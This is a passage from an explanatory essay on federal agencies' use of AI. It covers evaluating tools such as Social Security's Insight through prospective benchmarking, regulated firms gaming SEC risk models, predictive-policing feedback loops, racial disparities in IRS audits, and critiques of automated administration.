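These terms address part of Mulligan and Bamberger's complaint. GSA took two rounds of public comment on drafts and plans another when it turns the clause into a formal regulation. But the comments concerned general contract terms, not the cutoff or objective of any particular tool. The right to test a model is also of little use to an agency with nobody to design the test, and vendors will often be the first to judge whether a change is material.

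The safeguards also depend on how officials classify a use of AI. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, said that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category that requires closer risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

### Staff cuts

As these rules gave agencies more to do, the government was losing staff. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, describes a hiring freeze in early 2025 and the departure of 23,000 federal workers through buyouts, firings and resignations. Agencies then announced "AI-first" strategies. The 23,000 figure covers only the first months and includes all kinds of workers, so it does not show how many technical experts left. But in March 2025 GSA closed 18F, an in-house team that had built software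 for other agencies and advised them on what to buy.

Cuts to ordinary staff also matter. The investigators who questioned the SEC's risk ratings were not programmers, but they knew what a suspicious disclosure looked like and had time to ask about it. The Agriculture Department official who called human review "untenable" was describing the loss of the staff that internal due process depends on.

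### Results at Social Security

The best-known results come from the Appeals Council's pilot of case clustering, which let reviewers handle similar cases together. The 2020 article gives the agency's figures as a 7% gain in productivity and a 12.5% reduction in errors. But branch chiefs chose whether to take part, and the agency compared the branches that did with those that refused. Such a comparison mixes two things:

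observed difference = effect of the tool + difference that would have existed anyway

Chiefs who volunteer for a pilot may also run better branches. If the volunteers' branches were already 7% more productive, the same figures would appear even if clustering had no effect. Comparing each branch with its own past would remove lasting differences of this kind. It would not remove the effect of a chief starting to pay closer attention to speed and errors when the pilot began, which is Engstrom and Ho's concern.

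The evidence on Insight has the same weakness, because the employees who chose to use it may already have been more motivated. In April 2019, Social Security's inspector general said management should "define objectives in measurable terms" so that it could assess the software's performance.

Engstrom and Ho illustrate the danger of vague objectives with Sunnyvale, a California city that the Clinton administration called a model of data-driven government in 1993. Sunnyvale tracked thousands of measures and combined them into a performance index. When the index fell, the city changed the weights, and when that did not help, it dropped the index. An agency that can redefine success after seeing the results will have trouble learning whether its AI works.

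### Prospective benchmarking

The 2020 article proposes prospective benchmarking as a remedy. When an agency adopts a tool, it has staff decide a random sample of cases without the tool, then compares the results with those of cases where staff used it. Engstrom and Ho call this putting a "human alongside the loop". For example, Social Security could switch off Insight for some drafts, and the SEC could have investigators examine some advisers without seeing their risk scores.

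Here is an invented example. An agency has 10,000 disability claims and selects 400 at random. Adjudicators decide these without the tool and grant 50%. For the other 9,600 they use the tool and grant 58%. The standard error, which measures how much the 8-point gap would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.50 × 0.50 / 400 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 9,600) ≈ 0.0255

or about 2.6 percentage points. The gap is therefore about three standard errors (0.08 / 0.0255 ≈ 3.1). If the tool made no difference, a gap this large would occur less than once in 500 such samples. A 95% confidence interval for the tool's effect runs from about 3 to 13 points.

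The calculation assumes that the claims are independent and that the same mix of adjudicators handles both groups. Social Security judges grant claims at very different rates, so if only four judges decided the 400 claims, the result might reflect those judges' habits more than the tool's effect. The agency would need to spread the sample across many judges.

The result would show that the tool changed decisions, but not which decisions were right. Adjudicators might be deferring to the tool and granting weak claims, or the tool might be finding evidence that they would otherwise miss. The 2020 article quotes the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who observed that no objective outside standard exists for an accurate disability decision. The agency could have a team of experienced adjudicators review claims from both groups without knowing which group each claim came from. Engstrom and Ho suggest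 that such team reviews could set the standard for how staff should handle cases.

Even so, the sample would give the agency information that other safeguards could not. Benchmarking measures a tool's effects, while an impact assessment only predicts them, usually before the tool is in use. The agency could also repeat the benchmarking to notice when the model had become outdated. Benchmarking works even for a purchased tool whose vendor keeps the details secret, because the agency needs only the decisions. It also keeps some staff in practice at deciding cases unaided.

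### Objections to benchmarking

The obvious objection is that, if the tool works, the agency gives up its benefits in the reserved cases. In the example this affects 4% of claims, but a smaller sample would reveal less. With 100 claims instead of 400, the same 8-point gap would be only about 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Similarly, if a tenth of claimants had chronic back pain, even a sample of 400 would include only about 40 of them, and an 8-point gap in their grant rate would be about one standard error. An agency that wanted to detect an error affecting such a small group would have to sample more of its members. Engstrom and Ho do not specify how large the sample should be or how often to test.

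Benchmarking also treats similar claimants differently. If the tool helps people win valid claims, those randomly placed in the sample lose that help. The best reply is that the agency does not yet know whether the tool helps or harms, and that offices already assign judges to claimants at random. This reply weakens as evidence accumulates. Engstrom and Ho accept that the case for using a tool everywhere is strongest once an agency has thoroughly validated it. An agency could also correct errors in the sample afterward, as long as it kept the original decisions for the comparison.

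Human decisions are also flawed. A tool might differ from adjudicators because it avoids their mistakes, so the agency should not treat their decisions as the correct answers. Using the tool may have changed how adjudicators work, too. Someone used to Insight may look mainly for the errors it flags and overlook any that it misses. Adjudicators' decisions would then match the software's, and the agency might wrongly conclude that the software was reliable. Engstrom and Ho would include people with substantial experience from before the tool, but the Appeals Council adopted Insight in 2016, and fewer such people remain each year.

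Reviewers may also have a stake in the result. Those who fear for their jobs could work unusually hard to find what the tool misses, and those who support the tool could copy its approach. Engstrom and Ho reply that the extra effort might improve the tool, and that a review done in teams would be harder to distort.

Engstrom and Ho doubt that many agencies would adopt benchmarking voluntarily, because agencies have more reason to advertise successes than to find out that a tool has failed. Congress or the president could require benchmarking, or courts could treat decisions made with an untested tool as arbitrary. Court rulings would not affect the many tools that never come before a court.

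### Evaluation in 2026

Ho has continued to press for evaluation. In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that static benchmarks, internal demonstrations and short trials reveal little about how AI performs in real use or whom it affects. They want continuing evaluation with a basis in law. In another article, Ho argues that evaluation is part of due process and is implicit in the Supreme Court's test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Under that test, judges weigh the value of extra safeguards, which is hard to do if nobody has measured how often the existing procedure goes wrong.

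Published tests of AI models are a poor substitute for an agency's own. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) examined more than 1,300 papers on benchmarks, using a language model whose work experts had validated. It found no benchmark that met all four of its criteria: testing a whole process, being realistic, being specific to the public sector and reporting measures that matter there. Data from a tool in use has limits too. J-PAL, a research center known for randomized trials of antipoverty programs, warns in its *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026) that figures on engagement and technical performance cannot by themselves show whether a program improves people's lives.

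In November 2026, Danielle Sutton, Vera Lummis and Ho published *A Blueprint for Evaluating AI in Public Administration*. Stanford HAI's *Government, Public Administration* page describes it as a guide for agencies on evaluating AI tools effectively in high-stakes public services. Engstrom and Ho had first proposed benchmarking more than six years earlier, when agencies had far fewer tools to evaluate.

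Pahlka's work points to a problem with all such proposals, since safeguards also use up capacity. Staff who document compliance have less time to improve a tool or decide claims. An agency with few experts may respond by avoiding useful AI or by filling in the forms without testing much. This is a stronger argument against paperwork than against benchmarking, which produces evidence about whether the tool works. But benchmarking also takes staff time, because adjudicators have to decide a random sample of cases.

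## Gaming, unequal effects and political legitimacy

A model that passes an agency's tests can still become less useful once people learn to game it by changing its inputs without changing the conduct the agency wants to measure. Engstrom and Ho connect gaming with unequal effects because, as their 2020 article explains, wealthy firms are likely to be better at it than their poorer competitors.

### How gaming works

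Suppose an investment adviser charges clients a hidden fee, and the SEC's model tends to give vague descriptions of fees a high risk rating. The adviser could comply with the law by dropping the fee, or game the model by keeping the fee and rewriting its filing until the rating falls. Ordinary legal planning changes what the adviser does in a way the law permits, such as turning away new clients to stay below the size at which it must file. Rewording can also be harmless. If an honest adviser received a high rating only because of clumsy phrasing, a clearer filing would make the rating more accurate.

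A firm can learn what an agency's model reacts to without seeing its code. Engstrom and Ho give the example of the Patent and Trademark Office, which can use image recognition to find existing trademarks that resemble a new one. An applicant could in theory build its own model to find images that the software would treat as distinctive, even if a shopper would confuse them with another company's logo. Computer scientists call such inputs adversarial. Engstrom and Ho also suggest that major investment banks, which employ many people with quantitative training, could reverse-engineer the SEC's tools and protect their own advisers from scrutiny.

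Small firms might be harmed when large firms game an agency's risk scores. In an invented example, the agency oversees 100 large firms and 900 small ones, and it inspects the 100 firms with the highest scores. At first these are 60 large firms and 40 small ones, and half of each group are breaking the law. Then 40 of the 60 large firms reword their filings and drop off the list. The 40 firms that replace them are all small, and only a fifth of them are breaking the law.

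| | Before rewording | After rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Large firms inspected | 60 | 20 |
| Small firms inspected | 40 | 80 |
| Violations found at large firms | 30 | 10 |
| Violations found at small firms | 20 | 28 |

A small firm's chance of inspection has doubled, from 4.4% to 8.9%, although no firm has changed its conduct. The agency also finds 38 violations instead of 50.

Some violators change their conduct just enough to avoid detection. In the 2020 article, Engstrom and Ho describe how a model might learn to recognize the transactions behind an illegal tax shelter, and the tax industry might then move on to new schemes. The model will catch these only if they resemble the old ones closely enough, so the agency has to keep updating it.

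### Disclosure and secrecy

An agency can make gaming harder by keeping its criteria secret, but then people cannot challenge them. Secrecy also hinders some firms more than others. A large bank may still work out what the model responds to, while a two-person firm has neither the staff to do this nor any published criteria to consult.

How much an agency would lose by disclosing its model depends on how easily the people it monitors can manipulate the data. An investment adviser writes its own filing and can easily reword it. The SEC's trading records come from brokers, so a trader can usually change them only by trading differently, which may make insider trading less profitable. An agency could publish the factors that are hard to fake, along with the model's objective and error rates, and withhold the rest.

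Random inspections also help, because rewording can't affect which firms are chosen. But if the agency in the example reserved 10 of its 100 inspections for firms chosen at random, only one on average would go to a large firm. The agency could take years to notice that large firms with low scores were breaking the law.

### Contractors with clients on both sides

The chapter also discusses conflicts of interest among contractors that build tools for agencies. Suppose a company builds the SEC's risk model and also sells compliance software to investment advisers. Its engineers would know which features raise a risk rating, and advisers would pay for software that used this knowledge. Even if the company kept the two teams apart, it would have little reason to build a model that caused trouble for its best customers.

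An agency could require contractors to disclose which of the firms it regulates are their clients, or refuse to hire contractors with such clients. A strict ban might exclude most of the companies that understand the industry. In-house developers don't have this divided loyalty while they work for the agency, but they may later take their knowledge to a regulated firm.

### Feedback loops

A model can treat people unequally even if nobody games it. In the inspection example, the agency finds more violations at small firms than at large ones after the rewording because it visits more small firms. If it trained its next model on those totals, it might send inspectors to even more small firms. Yet the violation rate was higher among the large firms it inspected, half of which were breaking the law, compared with 35% of the small ones.

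Researchers have studied this problem most closely in policing. Ensign, Friedler and Neville (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used a mathematical model to prove why software can keep sending police back to the same neighborhoods regardless of the true crime rate. A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows the mechanism. A patrol discovers a crime 11% of the time in one district and 10% of the time in another. Each week the police divide their patrols in proportion to the previous week's discoveries. After n weeks, the ratio of patrols in the first district to patrols in the second is

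R(n) = R(0) × (0.11 / 0.10)ⁿ

If the police start with equal patrols in both districts, a one-point difference in crime gives the first district almost 11 times as many patrols as the second after 25 weeks, or about 92% of the total. If the two districts had the same crime rate, the ratio would stay where it started, even if it started unequal.

Dividing discoveries by the number of patrols solves the problem here because it recovers the true rates. Ensign and colleagues similarly correct the loop by changing the data that goes into the software, not the software itself. They also found that crimes reported by residents weaken the loop but cannot remove it.

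In the 2020 article, Engstrom and Ho warn of a similar risk at the SEC, whose tools learn from trades and advisers that staff have already found suspicious. In 2016 the SEC approved the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database meant to cover every quote, order and trade in American stocks and options. The database could give the tools a better picture of ordinary trading, but it would not show which trades were illegal. Engstrom and Ho contrast the SEC with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, which audits some people at random.

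### Racial disparities in tax audits

Those random audits made possible one of the most detailed studies of an American enforcement algorithm. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024), on which Ho was a senior author, examined about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for 2014, along with nearly 72,000 random audits from several years. Ordinary audits reveal errors only on the returns the IRS chose to examine, while the random ones let the researchers estimate what other selection rules would have found.

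The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from name and neighborhood. They calculated the gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers in two ways. One method counts a taxpayer with a 60% probability as 60% Black and 40% non-Black, which mixes the groups and tends to understate the gap. The other fits a straight line relating audits to the probability and tends to overstate it. The true gap lies between the two results under conditions that the researchers checked against self-reported race for some taxpayers.

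They estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The gap was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points, when the overall audit rate was 0.54%. Black taxpayers made 21% of claims for the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers on low and moderate incomes, but faced 43% of the audits concerning it, according to Time. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* attributes nearly 80% of the gap to differences in audit rates between Black and other claimants, and 15% to the IRS auditing claimants more than other taxpayers.

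Elzayn and colleagues traced much of the gap among claimants to what the IRS had designed its model to find. The main program searched for people who had claimed too much in credits and gave less weight to unreported income. Suppose one taxpayer hides business income and underpays by $10,000, of which $1,000 is an excess credit, while another wrongly claims a child and receives $3,000 too much. Ranking taxpayers by excess credits would select the second, but ranking them by total unpaid tax would select the first. The claimants with the most unpaid tax were disproportionately non-Black, while Black claimants appeared more likely to break the rules on claiming children.

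The second finding complicates the case against the IRS, since a real difference in one kind of error explains part, but not all, of the gap. The researchers suggest that the data on family relationships may predict errors less well for some groups. They also found that the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts.

In the researchers' simulations, the IRS could find more money by targeting all unpaid tax, while auditing the same number of claimants and a smaller share of Black taxpayers. These audits would cost more, because the IRS can often check a claimed child by mail, but business income usually takes more work. IRS managers have said their goal is to select taxpayers "solely" by their risk of breaking the rules, but someone still has to decide which rules matter most.

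The IRS (2023) told Congress in a letter that its own work had confirmed the general results and that it had begun to change how it selected claims for audit. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity (2024) pressed for further action, noting that the gap also affected Black taxpayers who did not claim the credit.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, followed up in 2025 with *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024*. It reported that the IRS had cut the number of Earned Income Tax Credit audits and introduced a new scoring model. The IRS was also preparing or testing two machine-learning models, one of which looked for errors in business expenses. But it had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. It had done a preliminary analysis of the new model's racial effects but considered it too early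 to report the results.

The study also suggests a partial answer to the dilemma over disclosure. The IRS showed some of the researchers its confidential selection process and limited what they could publish about it. The researchers found the disparity and explained much of its cause without telling taxpayers how to avoid an audit. But this depended on the agency's cooperation, and outsiders cannot check everything the researchers saw.

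### Cheaper detection and private lawsuits

Engstrom and Ho also see political benefits in better enforcement tools. They suggest in the 2020 article that cheaper detection could help poorly funded agencies keep up with wealthy companies, and might reverse a decades-long shift toward private lawsuits. One explanation for that shift is that Congress gave people a right to sue companies that break the law to avoid paying for enforcement out of the federal budget.

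Suppose an agency has $10 million and spends $60,000 finding each violator and $40,000 prosecuting it. It can afford 100 cases. If AI halves the cost of finding violators, it can afford about 142. Even if finding them cost nothing, it could afford only 250. This invented example suggests that AI could make public enforcement more attractive to Congress, but that the benefit would be limited because the agency would still have to pay lawyers to prosecute each case.

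Apart from any savings, one reason to let people sue is that a private lawsuit can go ahead even when a president does not want the agency to act. If AI makes it easier for political appointees to decide which violations an agency pursues, Congress may have more reason to keep private lawsuits, even if they cost more overall.

### Control from the center

Engstrom and colleagues warned in the 2020 report that badly managed AI could erode agencies' human expertise. In the 2020 article, Engstrom and Ho are also concerned about the judges who decide benefit and immigration cases. Software such as Social Security's Insight checks every draft decision against the same list of flags, so whoever controls the list can influence thousands of decisions at once.

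Some central control may be welcome because judges' grant rates vary widely. But the law can give agency judges' independence little protection. Only a letter exempted immigration judges from performance reviews, and the government later withdrew the exemption, which gave the president more control over them. A tool that shows managers where each judge departs from policy could have a similar effect without any change in the rules.

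Engstrom and Ho also worry about automation bias, people's tendency to defer too much to a machine's output. A judge who receives a finished draft may come to sign it much as people sign standard contracts. Eugene Volokh, who proposed the thought experiment about robot judges, would assess them by the quality of their decisions, not by how they reach them. Engstrom and Ho reply that, without an outside standard of accuracy, changing how decisions are made also changes the decisions themselves.

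Hearings may also matter to claimants for other reasons. In an online review quoted in the 2020 article, one claimant praised a judge's kindness "even though I was denied." Engstrom and Ho suggest that AI could give judges more time to listen by taking over routine work. It could also give agencies a reason to hold fewer hearings.

Engstrom and Ho warn that people may stop supporting a more capable government, even where its tools work well, if they come to believe that wealthy firms can manipulate the algorithms.

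### Automation and the case for agencies

Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron go further in *The Automated Administrative State: A Crisis of Legitimacy*. Congress gives agencies broad powers largely because their staff have expertise and can respond flexibly to new problems. Calo and Citron argue that an agency that hands its decisions to software it does not understand loses those advantages and the case for its own authority. They support agencies adopting new technology, but only where it strengthens the reasons for having agencies.

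Calo and Citron's criticism is strongest where software replaces a judgment that Congress entrusted to experts, such as a nurse's assessment of how much care a person needs. It is weaker for the SEC's insider trading tools, which search more than six billion trading records, far too many for staff to read. Calo and Citron differ in tone from Engstrom and Ho partly because the two pairs studied different systems. The state benefit systems that Calo and Citron discuss mostly follow fixed rules, while Engstrom and Ho looked at federal tools that agency staff had built and that colleagues could often choose not to use.

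Several federal projects in 2025 and 2026 were less favorable cases. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported on a tool from the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team President Trump had set up that January. The team's slides suggested the tool could help eliminate about 100,000 of some 200,000 federal regulations. The housing department had used it to review more than 1,000 sections of regulations in under two weeks, and an employee there said it had made several errors. ProPublica's *Government by AI?* (2026) reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and that its top lawyer had told staff he wanted "good enough" rules.

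Agencies also began using AI in enforcement and benefits decisions. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department was using AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for apparent support for Hamas, so that it could cancel their visas. In January 2026 Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people, began a trial in six states in which companies use AI to help decide whether it should cover certain treatments. The companies receive a share of what Medicare saves on care they help to reject as unnecessary, which gives them a reason to reject too much. A clinician must review each refusal but may work for the same company.

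*How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026) accuses authoritarian leaders and technology oligarchs of using AI to "hollow out public institutions". The federal projects give this some support, but political leaders could have cut regulations or canceled visas without AI, and news reports cannot show how much the software changed the results. The projects fit Calo and Citron's narrower argument better. In the deregulation project, officials at the center set the goal of cutting half of all regulations, and the software reduced the need for the specialists who might have objected.

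When political leaders order staff to use a tool and to meet a target with it, the staff have much less power to demand reasons. This also weakens the internal due process that Engstrom and Ho hoped for.

Public comment and judicial review normally still apply when an agency repeals a regulation with AI's help, but they may not apply when the agency adjusts an enforcement model to give less weight to one kind of violation.
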